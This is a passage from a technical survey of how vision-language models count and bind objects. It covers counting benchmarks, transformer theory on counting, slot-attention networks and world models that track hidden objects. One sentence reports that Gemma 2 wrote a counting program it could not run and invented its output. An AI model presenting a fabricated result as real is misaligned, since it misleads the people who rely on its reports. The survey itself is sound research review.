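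- Seven test difficult conditions: dense symbols, aerial views, very small objects, partly hidden objects, objects that are absent, objects with an unusual number of parts, and look-alikes such as plastic fruit among real fruit.

Every model had to reply with a single integer, and only exact answers were marked correct. At least half of the true counts are 3 or lower, so the average score is weak evidence of how well the models count large numbers of objects.

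The effect of size is clearest in Qwen3.5, an open family of models from February 2026. The table shows four of the models, with accuracy in percent and number of parameters in billions.

| Subset | 4 | 9 | 35 | 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic counting | 80.8 | 86.8 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Difference between two groups | 67.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Very small objects | 42.6 | 50.5 | 60.4 | 58.4 |
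| Partly hidden objects | 55.3 | 64.1 | 65.0 | 64.1 |
| Unusual number of parts | 44.2 | 42.3 | 46.6 | 47.9 |
| Absent objects | 87.6 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| Dense symbols | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| All 20 subsets | 68.6 | 71.4 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, averaged 76.9 percent, 8.3 points more than a model one-hundredth its size. Most of that gain was already present in the 27-billion-parameter model, which averaged 75.9 percent, slightly more than the 122-billion-parameter model. Total parameter counts exaggerate the differences between these models, because the 122- and 397-billion-parameter models use only about 10 and 17 billion parameters for each token, while the 27-billion-parameter model uses all of its parameters.

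Reasoning helped more than size did. Deng and colleagues ran six Qwen3.5 models with reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised accuracy by 10.6 to 15.4 points, with the smallest model gaining 15.4 and the largest 13.1. The scores in the table seem to include reasoning, since it is on by default in these models. If they do, the smallest model would score about 53 percent without reasoning and the largest about 64 percent, so the smallest model with reasoning would outscore the largest without it. Requiring a single integer as the answer probably enlarges the gain, because a model with reasoning off cannot write out intermediate steps.

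Deng and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is reasoning about the objects, not perceiving them. They note that Qwen3.5-27B answered 90.7 percent of the basic questions correctly but only 76.0 percent of those about the difference between two groups. However, finding a difference requires two correct counts. If each count had an independent 90.7 percent chance of being right, both would be right 82.3 percent of the time, which would account for more than half of the drop. The conclusion fits InternVL3.5-38B better, because its accuracy fell from 79.7 to 35.0 percent, far below the 63.5 percent expected from two independent counts.

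### Where strong models still fail

The dense subset consists of computer-drawn symbols on a blank canvas. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 49 percent, while Qwen3.5-27B reached 20 percent and most open models scored below 10 percent. Deng and colleagues suspect that vision encoders can't distinguish so many crowded objects.

Gemini's errors seem to come from occasional large miscounts, though, rather than general imprecision. It came within 5 percent of the true number on 79 of the 100 pictures, yet its mean absolute error was 10.5. No picture in HoloCount has more than 149 objects, so its errors on the 18 pictures where it was off by more than 10 percent must average over 40. The model might sometimes lose track of which objects it has counted. The number of objects alone can't explain the errors, because the same model counted plain black dots much more reliably in the tests by Jia and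 colleagues.

Deng and colleagues tested partly hidden objects using photographs in which two objects' bounding boxes overlap with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.85. The Qwen3.5 models improved between 4 and 9 billion parameters, then levelled off at about 64 percent. Model size made even less difference for objects with an unusual number of parts, such as a lobster with one claw. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score on these, at 73.6 percent.

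But Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst when the correct answer was zero, scoring 55.2 percent. Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.4 percent, while Qwen3-VL-8B, a much weaker counter overall, scored 96.4 percent. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models become reluctant to answer "zero", but their results within model families don't support this. Gemma 3 improved from 80.4 percent at 4 billion parameters to 87.2 percent at 27 billion, and Qwen3-VL improved from 96.4 percent at 8 billion to 98.0 percent at 32 billion.

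A low threshold for reporting that something is present could explain both of Gemini's results. It would help the model notice an unexpected part but lead it to count objects that are absent. The same model reported flaws in half of the real photographs in *SALART-VQA*, which fits this explanation. If it is right, some gains on altered pictures come with more false alarms, and a test needs questions about both unexpected parts and absent objects to detect the trade-off.

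### A test from 2024 that is nearly solved

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tests models on seven visual tasks that people find trivial: counting the crossings of two lines, deciding whether two circles touch or overlap, naming the circled letter in a word, counting overlapping shapes, counting nested squares, counting the rows and columns of a grid, and counting the coloured paths between two stations on a simple map.

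Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of the time, averaged 77.8 percent, with scores ranging from 92 percent on the nested-squares task to 58 percent on the map task. GPT-4o averaged 50.2 percent and scored only 76 percent on the two-circle task, where guessing gives 50 percent.

Much of the difficulty came from the shapes being close together. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved the overlapping circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in counting them rose from 66 to 100 percent. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted pictures with more than five overlapping circles, it almost always answered "five", probably because the pictures resemble the familiar five-ring Olympic logo.

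The vision encoders of two small open models kept the information needed for the two-circle and line tasks. Probes on their averaged patch features solved both tasks with at least 99.4 percent accuracy, but the full models did little better than chance on the line task. Reasoning didn't close this gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 72.8 percent and its reasoning version 71.6 percent, and the open reasoning model QVQ scored almost 12 points lower than Qwen2-VL, its non-reasoning counterpart.

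Later scores come from Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the Qwen models.

| Model | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 50.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 2025 | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2026 | 92.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2026 | 96.9% |

The test as a whole is now close to solved, with Qwen reporting a total of 96.9 percent. Qwen gives no scores for single tasks, but the total limits how low any of them can be. The original average gives equal weight to eight scores, because it counts overlapping circles and pentagons separately. If Qwen used the same weights, no score can be more than 25 points below 100, so even the map task must have risen from 58 to at least 75 percent.

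Better training and reasoning are more likely explanations for the progress than size or a new architecture, though the scores don't separate the effects of the two. Size can't explain it, since Qwen3.5-4B beat a model almost 60 times as large from the previous generation by 13 points. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspected that the errors arise because a VLM encodes the picture before it takes the question into account. Qwen describes the training of Qwen3.5 as "early fusion", but the model still has a separate vision encoder, so a new architecture isn't the obvious cause.

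Newer models may also have been trained on drawings like the ones in this test, because the code that generates them has been public since 2024. In *Object Counting Across Modalities*, a survey of about 620 papers, Owusu and Sheshappanavar (2026) warn that models exploit regularities in a few old counting benchmarks and still fail on new diagnostic ones. Qwen3.5-4B fits this pattern, scoring 96.3 percent on CountBench, an older set of counting questions, but only 80.8 percent on the similar basic questions in HoloCount.

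Size matters more on BabyVision, a newer test of basic visual skills. Without tools, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 19.1 percent and the 27-billion-parameter model 34.8 percent, and Alibaba Cloud reports 43.3 percent for the largest. Letting the models run code raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score to 44.6 percent and the largest model's to 52.3 percent, but lowered the smallest model's to 16.0 percent. Evidently, a tool helps only a model that can use it well. But BabyVision isn't a counting test, so it is only indirect evidence about the failures discussed here.

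### Theoretical limits on counting in transformers

In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) asked what a transformer needs to count how often the last item in a list appears in that list. The answer depends on the embedding dimension (d), the number of different kinds of item (m), and the list's length (n).

If the embedding dimension d is at least as large as the number of kinds of item m, one layer is enough to count them, because each kind can have its own entry in the embedding. For the list a, b, a, c, a, the embeddings are (1, 0, 0) for a, (0, 1, 0) for b and (0, 0, 1) for c. Attention with equal weights averages the embeddings of the five items to give (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and multiplying the first entry by the length of the list gives 3, the number of a's. The network needs the length because writing the list twice doubles the counts but leaves the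 average the same.

If there are more kinds of item than embedding dimensions, some embeddings must overlap, so items of one kind add to the tally of another. With 100 kinds in 50 dimensions, at least one pair of embeddings overlaps by 1/√99, or about 0.1. If a list has 25 items of each of these two kinds, the tally is off by about 2.5.

Another method needs far fewer dimensions, only slightly more than the logarithm of m. The last item attends only to items that match it, so if there are c of them, each gets a weight of 1/c. The network then has to turn 1/c back into c. This is harder for large counts because their weights are closer together. Counts of two and three give 0.50 and 0.33, while 99 and 100 give 0.0101 and 0.0100. Yehudai and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer needs a width that grows in proportion to n to recover c from 1/c.

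Finding how often the most frequent item appears is harder, because the model has to keep track of every kind of item at once. For a single layer with h attention heads and p bits of precision, the product d·h·p must grow at least in proportion to the smaller of m and n. The proof splits a list into two halves and lets each item appear at most once in each half. To tell whether any item appears twice, the model has to compare the halves, and all its information about the first half has to fit through one layer's attention. The argument doesn't apply to deeper models, because they can spread the information over all positions before combining it.

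The result that covers any depth makes a different assumption, that each layer can amplify a small difference only so much. For a list with N copies of one item followed by the item to count, the worst error is at least

N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)ᴸ·R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where L is the number of layers, H the number of heads per layer, R the maximum length of an embedding, and K₁ and K₂ limit the amplification by attention and by the rest of the layer. The more kinds of item there are, the more similar the two closest embeddings must be, and a network that can't amplify the difference between them will give both nearly the same count.

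For a real model, this bound is very weak. Qwen3.5-4B has 248,320 possible tokens and embeddings with 2,560 entries, and the one-entry-per-kind method would need 97 times as many entries. But m^(1/d) − 1 is only 0.0049, so with R = 1 and no amplification, the formula would guarantee an error only for lists of more than about 410 items. If each of the 32 layers could double a difference, that threshold would rise to almost two trillion items. The theorem is also at best a rough guide to this model, because only a quarter of its layers use ordinary attention.

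Yehudai and colleagues also trained small transformers to count. Accuracy declined gradually as the number of kinds of item grew, and larger embeddings, more layers and more heads delayed the decline. They then tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on lists of up to 30 items. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 got much worse as the lists grew, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did far better. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the difference to training on code, mathematics and artificial logic exercises.

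They treat the remaining errors as inherent in the architecture. That conclusion is too strong, because these lists contained only two, four or eight kinds of item. Embeddings with thousands of entries have ample room for eight kinds, so crowding is unlikely to have caused the errors.

### Intermediate steps, tools and images

The limits apply to a model that has to produce the count in one step. A model that writes a running total can process one item, write the new total, and use it in the next step. The amount of computation then grows with the list, and no layer has to turn 1/100 into 100.

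When a model counts step by step, each step still has to be right. If it handles 99 percent of items correctly, it gets through 25 items without a mistake 78 percent of the time, but through 100 items only 37 percent of the time. Gemma 2 still got worse with longer lists when Yehudai and colleagues let it reason in steps. In one case it added an item that wasn't in the list and counted seven instead of six. In another, it wrote a program to do the counting and, unable to run it, made up the output.

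Letting a model run a program removes the errors in adding up, since the program counts a list of any length exactly. But the program needs a list, which already exists for text, while for a picture the model first has to find the objects.

The theorems don't set a limit for images because they concern lists in which every item is one token and identical items have identical embeddings. In a picture, objects and patches don't match one to one, and two identical cups get different embeddings because they are in different places. Crowding by different kinds of object also isn't a good explanation for errors in counting plain black dots, since there is only one kind to count. The difficulty of turning 1/c into c could carry over to vision transformers, which also average with attention, but Yehudai and colleagues ran no experiments with images.

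### How the explanations fit the evidence

Model size alone explains little of the difference in performance. Larger models are better at basic counting and at counting small objects, but on HoloCount a hundredfold increase in size raised scores less than reasoning did. Size also made little difference when objects had an unusual number of parts, and the largest DINOv2 model was not the best at binding.

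Training matters more, but more data of the same kind isn't always enough. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned image generators counted no better after training on 500,000 pictures than on 5,000. Data that targets a specific weakness has worked better. Training on pairs of pictures that differ in one damaged body part reduced FLUX.1-dev's anatomical errors, and worked examples taught Qwen2.5-VL to search by pointing. Neither improvement required a larger model. Better text encoders may also have helped newer image generators follow prompts with larger numbers.

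The evidence is mostly against a fixed limit in the architecture. Patch tokens hold nearly all the binding information in simple scenes, and probes can often read the correct small count from a model that gives a wrong answer. Some transformers now count well over 100 dots. A weaker limit could still exist for objects that share a patch, but more patches or separate crops can help without a new kind of network.

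The explanation that models lack a procedure has the most direct support, since reasoning improved every Qwen3.5 model that Deng and colleagues tested, without any change to the weights. But the benefit depends on the task. Reasoning did not improve results on the 2024 drawings at the time, and it raised accuracy on the altered pictures in CounterCount by less than four points. In both cases, the model may misread the picture at first and then base its reasoning on that mistake, as seems to have happened with the five-legged wolf.

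## Networks built around separate object slots

An ordinary vision transformer can learn to bind features, but its design doesn't reserve a place for each object. Object-centric networks add these places by compressing a picture into a small set of object slots, each a list of numbers. It is hard to get the right patches into each slot without labels that show where the objects are.

### How slot attention works

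Most current slot networks build on a method from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It starts with the embeddings of the image patches and works as follows:

1. Draw the initial slots at random from a single learned distribution.
2. Score how well each slot matches each patch, and turn each patch's scores into weights that add up to 1 across the slots.
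3. For each slot, average all the patches using these weights.
4. Update the slot with a small recurrent network, which combines its old value with the new average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually for three rounds in total.

Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, reduce this to a version with no learned parts, in which the average simply replaces the old slot. For slots sᵢ and patches xⱼ,

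wᵢⱼ = exp(β sᵢ·xⱼ) / Σₘ exp(β sₘ·xⱼ)

new sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

where β sets how sharply the weights favour the best match. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, for redness and blueness. Patches A (3, 0) and B (2, 1) come from a red ball, and patch C (0, 3) comes from a blue one. The slots start almost alike, at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and β is 1. The table shows slot 1's weight for each patch. Slot 2 gets the rest.

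| Round | A | B | C | New slot 1 | New slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.35 | (1.96, 1.04) | (1.35, 1.65) |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.14 | (2.35, 0.65) | (0.83, 2.17) |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.01 | (2.53, 0.47) | (0.33, 2.67) |

A slight initial difference has grown into a division between the two balls. This happens because the slots compete for each patch, so any weight one slot gains, the other loses. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights add up to 1 across the patches instead, so both slots could concentrate on A and ignore C.

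The formula also shows two limits. Slots that start out identical stay identical, which is one reason to draw their starting values at random. Two patches with the same embedding always get the same weights, so two identical balls can go to different slots only if the embeddings include information about position.

The network is trained to reconstruct its input image. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, which shows where that picture applies. The network combines the pictures according to their masks, and the loss measures how much the result differs from the original. The loss has no term for objects, but each slot has limited capacity, and one ball is easier to describe compactly than half of each of two balls. This encourages the network to give each ball its own slot.

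Slot attention works very well on simple computer-generated scenes. Locatello and colleagues scored its groupings, excluding the background, with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well the predicted and true groupings agree on which pairs of pixels belong together. Random groupings score about 0 and perfect ones 100. Slot attention scored 98.8 on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects. A version that filled the slots with a plain network, without competition between them, scored 60.4.

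### From simple scenes to photographs

The original method fails on photographs. Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, suggest that a network can quickly reduce its pixel error by matching colours, which helps it find objects only when each has its own colour. Even when they supplied slot attention with features from a pretrained vision transformer, reconstructing pixels produced striped masks instead of objects.

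DINOSAUR reconstructs the features of the pretrained network DINO instead of pixels. The loss is ‖y − h‖², where h is the list of patch features and y is the decoder's reconstruction from the slots. DINO's features vary much less within an object than pixels do, so a slot that covers one object can reconstruct them well. DINOSAUR was the first slot network to find a range of objects in ordinary photographs without labels or cues from motion or depth.

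Much of the grouping seems to come from the pretrained features. On the Pascal VOC photographs, Joy and colleagues replaced slot attention with their version without learned parts. They measured mean best overlap, which is the highest IoU between each true object and any predicted mask, averaged over the objects. The score fell only from 38.3 to 37.4 percent, while ordinary k-means clustering reached 30.5 percent. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) uses DINOv2's features to start the slots at likely object centres, and the slots converge in one iteration.

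*Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping* (2025) argues that target features from a frozen network limit how good the slots can become, and trains the target network together with the slots.

Results on photographs remain modest. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) reports a mean best overlap of 36.1 percent on COCO for FT-DINOSAUR, a leading version that also adjusts the pretrained encoder. DINOSAURv2, which leaves its DINOv2 encoder unadjusted, reached 28.4 percent.

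### Merged objects, split objects and parts

Researchers have to choose how many slots a network has. A network with seven can't give each person in a photograph of twelve people a separate slot, while one with too many splits single objects across slots. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) raised DINOSAUR's number of slots from 7 to 35, and its Rand index on COCO fell from 39.9 to 20.3. But on PACO, a set of photographs with labelled objects and parts, the same change raised the mean best overlap for whole objects from 18.2 to 23.1 percent. The best number therefore depends on the dataset, a problem *MetaSlot* (2025) tries to avoid by not fixing the number of slots.

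Objects can also split across slots because the loss doesn't reward using one slot per object. If three slots together reconstruct a bus as well as one does, the loss is the same. *Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) starts training with a few slots, which have to cover large regions, and adds more later. *When Slots Compete* (2026) merges slots whose regions overlap.

The opposite error is to put similar objects into one slot. According to *unMORE* (2025), methods based on pretrained features tend to group whatever looks alike and miss the boundaries between objects. The decoder also affects grouping. Seitzer and colleagues compared a decoder that reconstructs all patches jointly with one that treats each slot separately. On COCO, the joint decoder's masks overlapped better with whole categories (39.7 percent) than with individual objects (31.6 percent), because it often put related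 objects together. The separate decoder had closer scores, 30.9 and 27.7 percent, and was better at telling individual objects apart.

Some of these errors have no agreed correction. A chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and four legs, and reconstruction gives no reason to prefer either description. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues built two networks with separate levels for objects and parts. One finds objects and then divides them, and the other finds parts and then groups them. On the PACO dataset, they located only 2.2 and 1.7 percent of the labelled parts with an IoU of at least 0.5. The researchers could check whether parts were assigned to the right object for fewer than 1 percent of all labelled parts, and the networks assigned more than 96 percent of those correctly.

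Labels can define what counts as an object. *HSA* (2026) tests a slot network with three levels of detail. Training on labelled masks raised the Rand index by 14 to 21 points, depending on the level. Training the levels to agree with each other, without mask labels, added less than one point.

### Whether segmenters make slots unnecessary

If slots need labelled masks to find the right objects, a segmenter trained on such masks may find them better. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* that it does. They compared slot networks with two segmenters, SAM and HQES, on artificial scenes with 11 to 23 realistic objects. HQES was trained on about 151,000 images, and neither segmenter had trained on these scenes.

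| Model | Rand index | Mean best overlap |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 71.1 | 24.2% |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 71.1 | 29.9% |
| HQES | 87.2 | 63.8% |
| SAM | 84.7 | 69.7% |

The gap in overlap probably exaggerates the difference in finding objects, because slot networks produce coarse masks and overlap also measures how well the outlines fit. But the segmenters also lead clearly on the Rand index. Unlike the slot networks, they had the advantage of training on human-drawn masks. That matters for explaining how infants learn to see objects, but much less for building a system that just needs to separate objects.

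Rubinstein and colleagues also tested whether separating objects helps classification. They cut out each object, classified it on a grey background, and used the result for the object that seemed to be in the foreground. On Waterbirds, where the background often suggests the wrong kind of bird, CLIP's accuracy on its worst group of pictures was 83.6 percent. It rose to 96.0 percent with HQES masks and 92.1 percent with FT-DINOSAUR masks.

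The program got these high scores by using the correct label to pick the best mask, which a real system couldn't do. When it had to choose without the label, the scores fell to 86.8 and 83.8 percent. On another dataset, choosing among HQES masks automatically did worse than using CLIP on the whole picture. A segmenter can therefore supply the objects, but the system still has to work out which one matters.

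Critics also cite the same-object probes as evidence that ordinary transformers learn binding without slots. Li and colleagues add that slot attention, as an external module, makes networks harder to scale and train, and they see a better training objective as an alternative. Separate slots might still help a later network use what the transformer has learned.

### New combinations of known features

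Advocates of slots expect them to help most with new combinations. A network that has seen red cubes and blue spheres should recognise a blue cube more easily if it represents each object separately and in the same format.

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested this in three artificial worlds. In one of them, CLEVRTex, each object is a combination of shape, size and material. They reserved 20 percent of the possible combinations for testing and trained on some or all of the rest. A small transformer then answered questions about each picture, using either DINOv2's 256 patch tokens or seven slots from DINOSAURv2. The table gives accuracy on pictures made from unseen combinations.

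| World | Combinations used in training | Two layers: patches | Two layers: slots | Five layers: patches | Five layers: slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex | 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| CLEVRTex | 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| CLEVRTex | 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Super-CLEVR | 10% | 60.9 | 60.6 | 68.1 | 64.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | 5% | 57.0 | 58.6 | 63.0 | 60.8 |
| Super-CLEVR | 1% | 49.7 | 50.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
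| MOVi-C | 80% | 57.5 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 59.2 |
| MOVi-C | 40% | 53.6 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| MOVi-C | 20% | 51.4 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots work better than patches when generalisation is hard. With the two-layer transformer, slots did better in eight of nine comparisons. With five layers, their advantage in the hardest version of each world was at most 0.4 points, and patches did better in five of the other six comparisons. This suggests that slots make information easier for a small network to use, and that a larger network can extract the same information from patches.

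Having fewer tokens doesn't fully explain the benefit. When the team added a learned layer that compressed the 256 patch tokens to seven, accuracy fell in 17 of 18 comparisons. Slots also saved computation. On the easiest version of Super-CLEVR, patches needed 1.5 times as much computation to match them. But the slot module had already trained on pictures from each world, while DINOv2 had not, so some of the gain may come from that training.

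Perfect separation wouldn't solve the problem either. Kapl and colleagues gave the question-answering network the true properties of every object, so it had no need to bind anything, and its remaining errors came from what it did with the objects. Its accuracy on unseen CLEVRTex combinations was almost 100 percent after training on 80 percent of the combinations, but below 80 percent after training on 20 percent.

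### Slots in a vision-language model

Singh and colleagues tested slots on photographs by using them as the visual input to a VLM. They trained the same language model, Qwen2-7B, with each encoder. SugarCrepe asks the model to choose between a true caption and a false one, such as one with swapped attributes. NaturalBench contains pairs of pictures and questions chosen so that a model can't do well without using the pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent.

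| Visual input | Tokens | General questions (VQAv2) | SugarCrepe | NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 45.8 | 53.3 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 patches | 196 | 74.9 | 88.1 | 9.9 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 7 | 66.2 | 78.2 | 6.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR slots | 7 | 66.1 | 81.2 | 5.4 |
| mFRESA slots | 7 | 69.9 | 83.2 | 6.8 |

mFRESA, the team's own model, reconstructs pixels and two kinds of features. It did best among the slot networks but still fell short of plain patches, even on the two tests that depend most on binding. Because the patches supply 28 times as many tokens, the comparison doesn't show whether grouping or compression causes the loss.

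Singh and colleagues also conclude that how well a network outlines objects is a poor guide to how useful it is. FT-DINOSAUR outlines objects much better than DINOSAURv2 but was no better at answering general questions. On SugarCrepe, FT-DINOSAUR scored three points higher than DINOSAURv2 when the language model was Qwen2-7B, but five points lower when it was the smaller Phi-2.

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues reduced the difference in size by passing every visual input through an adapter that outputs 64 tokens. With patches, the model answered 49.3 percent of questions about photographs correctly, compared with 47.5 percent for seven slots, 48.1 for 35 slots and 48.6 for the best network with a level for parts. Patches also led on captions, though the gaps were small.

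### Building the structure into the decoder

Slot attention may put the structure in the wrong place. *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) compared slot attention with a transformer that fills slots through ordinary attention. Both learned from scratch, using labels, to name the animals and backgrounds in realistic computer-generated pictures. Both were right on at least 99.8 percent of pictures with familiar combinations. The table gives their accuracy on new combinations.

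| New combination | Slot attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.002% | 0.008% |
| Animal and texture | 53.2% | 64.8% |
| Two animals | 98.0% | 95.9% |

A prediction counted only if every label was right, which makes the first row look especially bad. Still, competition between slots wasn't enough. The two animals never overlapped, which probably explains why both networks did well on new pairs. Encoders with large-scale pretraining did much better on the first two tests, but they needed far more data.

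Brady and colleagues explain the failure by comparing the two directions of the task. In the simplest case, a decoder draws a picture as a sum of separate contributions,

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

where z₁ might describe the animal and z₂ the background. Once it has learned to draw penguins in snow and camels in a desert, it can draw a penguin in a desert. Their theory also allows limited interactions between the slots. An encoder has to go from the picture back to the slots, and the team proves that the constraint it would need depends on the geometry of the images themselves, including images it has never seen. Designers can therefore build the right structure into a decoder much more easily than into an encoder.

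The program can use such a decoder for recognition by starting from the encoder's guess and searching for the slots whose drawing best matches the picture. It can also recombine known slots, draw the results, and train the encoder on them. This training greatly improved accuracy on new pairs of animal and background, and search improved it further. Only search was possible for textures, because an animal and its texture share a slot, but it also helped. Neither method needed additional pictures. The evidence so far comes from artificial scenes with one or two animals.

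## What the failures mean for world models

A world model represents the state of an environment and predicts how it will change. Unlike a program that labels photographs, which can treat each one separately, a world model builds each prediction on the one before. So it has to keep track of how many objects there are, which is which, and where the hidden ones are.

### What has to survive behind a screen

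Suppose two identical balls roll close together behind a screen, and only one comes out. A model that merged the balls on the way in goes wrong as follows:

| Event | Correct state | State after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Both balls approach | 2 visible | 1 visible |
| Both are behind the screen | 2 hidden | 1 hidden |
| One comes out | 1 visible, 1 hidden | 1 visible, none hidden |
| A third ball rolls behind the screen | It may hit the hidden ball | It crosses an empty space |

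In the third row, the merged model predicted that one ball would come out, and one did, so nothing prompts it to correct its count. The count will stay wrong until someone lifts the screen or something hits the hidden ball.

Which ball came out matters only if the balls differ. If one is heavier, for example, the model has to remember which ball took which path. An amodal mask can fill in the hidden part of a partly covered ball, but the ball here is completely hidden, so the model has to work out its position from memory.

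World models store information about objects in different ways. A video generator produces frames and usually has no separate list of objects, so the network has to represent a hidden ball in its activations or infer it from earlier frames. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) contrasts video generators with older world models, which typically keep an explicit state. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model from Meta, predicts the embeddings of missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. Object-structured models update a set of slots, ideally one per object.

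### Telling possible events from impossible ones

Psychologists test infants by measuring whether they look longer at impossible events. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method for models, using 1,416 computer-generated videos. The videos test whether models detect when a hidden object vanishes, changes its properties, moves discontinuously or passes through another object.

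Each scene has four videos, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, and a sudden change of direction is possible only with it. A model therefore can't succeed by learning that one kind of movement is always wrong.

For models that predict video, the researchers used prediction error to measure surprise, which should be higher for the impossible video. They asked VLMs whether each video was plausible, and three people rated each video. The table shows percent accuracy, with guessing at 50.

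| | Main set | Held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4 | 92.4 | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5 | 56.4 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| V-JEPA | 53.8 | 54.7 | 98.3 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 53.2 | – |
| Cosmos-Predict1-4B | 49.4 | 48.8 | 85.4 |

The models' main-set scores are the best of several runs, so they slightly overstate performance. The drop from the original IntPhys is still very large. The new videos have realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer occlusions, and the comparison doesn't show which of these causes the drop. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

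Prediction error might also be a poor measure of what a model represents. Probes don't rely on prediction error, but their scores aren't much higher. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) probed video generators and video encoders on IntPhys 2, and every model scored between about 55 and 68 percent. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?* (2026) reports about 58 percent for a large version of V-JEPA 2.

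### A hidden ball in embedding space

A score near chance doesn't show what a model predicts about a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested this directly. They rendered a moving ball, then hid the strip of the picture along its path from V-JEPA 2 and had the model predict the missing embeddings. They compared this prediction, ẑ, with the embeddings of two complete videos, one in which the ball continued and one in which it vanished:

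e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

A positive e means that the prediction is closer to the video with the ball. In the middle-sized of three versions, e was positive in 92 percent of 60 scenes just after the ball disappeared, but in none of them 0.27 seconds later. The largest version did little better.

The three versions did somewhat better with a stationary ball. From about half a second on, they predicted it in 13 to 41 percent of scenes on average, while copying the last view would have been right in 97 to 98 percent. When a box closed over the ball and carried it along, the middle version predicted the ball in 5 percent of scenes after half a second and in none after more than about a second.

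Information about the ball was available in V-JEPA 2's encoder, which turns the visible video into embeddings. A separate predictor fills in the missing embeddings. A probe on the encoder detected a visible ball every time, and it could tell whether a closed box contained a ball with 91 to 100 percent accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The same probe found the ball in only 2 percent of the predictor's outputs after half a second. Similarly, CLIP's image embedding holds colour bindings that the model doesn't use when it matches captions.

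"Lost" is a little too strong, because the average e only moved from +0.014 to −0.030 as the ball disappeared from the prediction, and a faint trace of it remained. The result also depends on the test. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90 percent of the remaining picture, as in the model's original training, the middle version kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. They suspect that the predictor normally fills a gap from its surroundings at the same moment and has little need to use earlier frames.

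A short training run can change this. After 3,000 steps on artificial scenes with boxes, the predictor predicted the ball in the box every time, and it did not predict one in boxes that had never held a ball. But it had learned something closer to a fixed assumption than a revisable memory. In the test without a box, it kept predicting the ball for up to 1.6 seconds in at least 65 percent of scenes, even when the final frames showed that the ball was gone.

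The same training raised accuracy on the original IntPhys from 84.2 to 93.3 percent. Training without any boxes raised it to about 94 percent, so a high score on that benchmark is no evidence that a model remembers what is in a box.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which predicts a video piece by piece, also did better when the hidden object stayed put. It predicted that a ball would be in a stationary box in 97 percent of 30 scenes after about one second and 87 percent after two. For a moving box, the figures were 53 and 23 percent. All these tests used one ball, so they don't show what happens when two identical balls go behind a screen.

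### Objects that vanish or multiply in generated video

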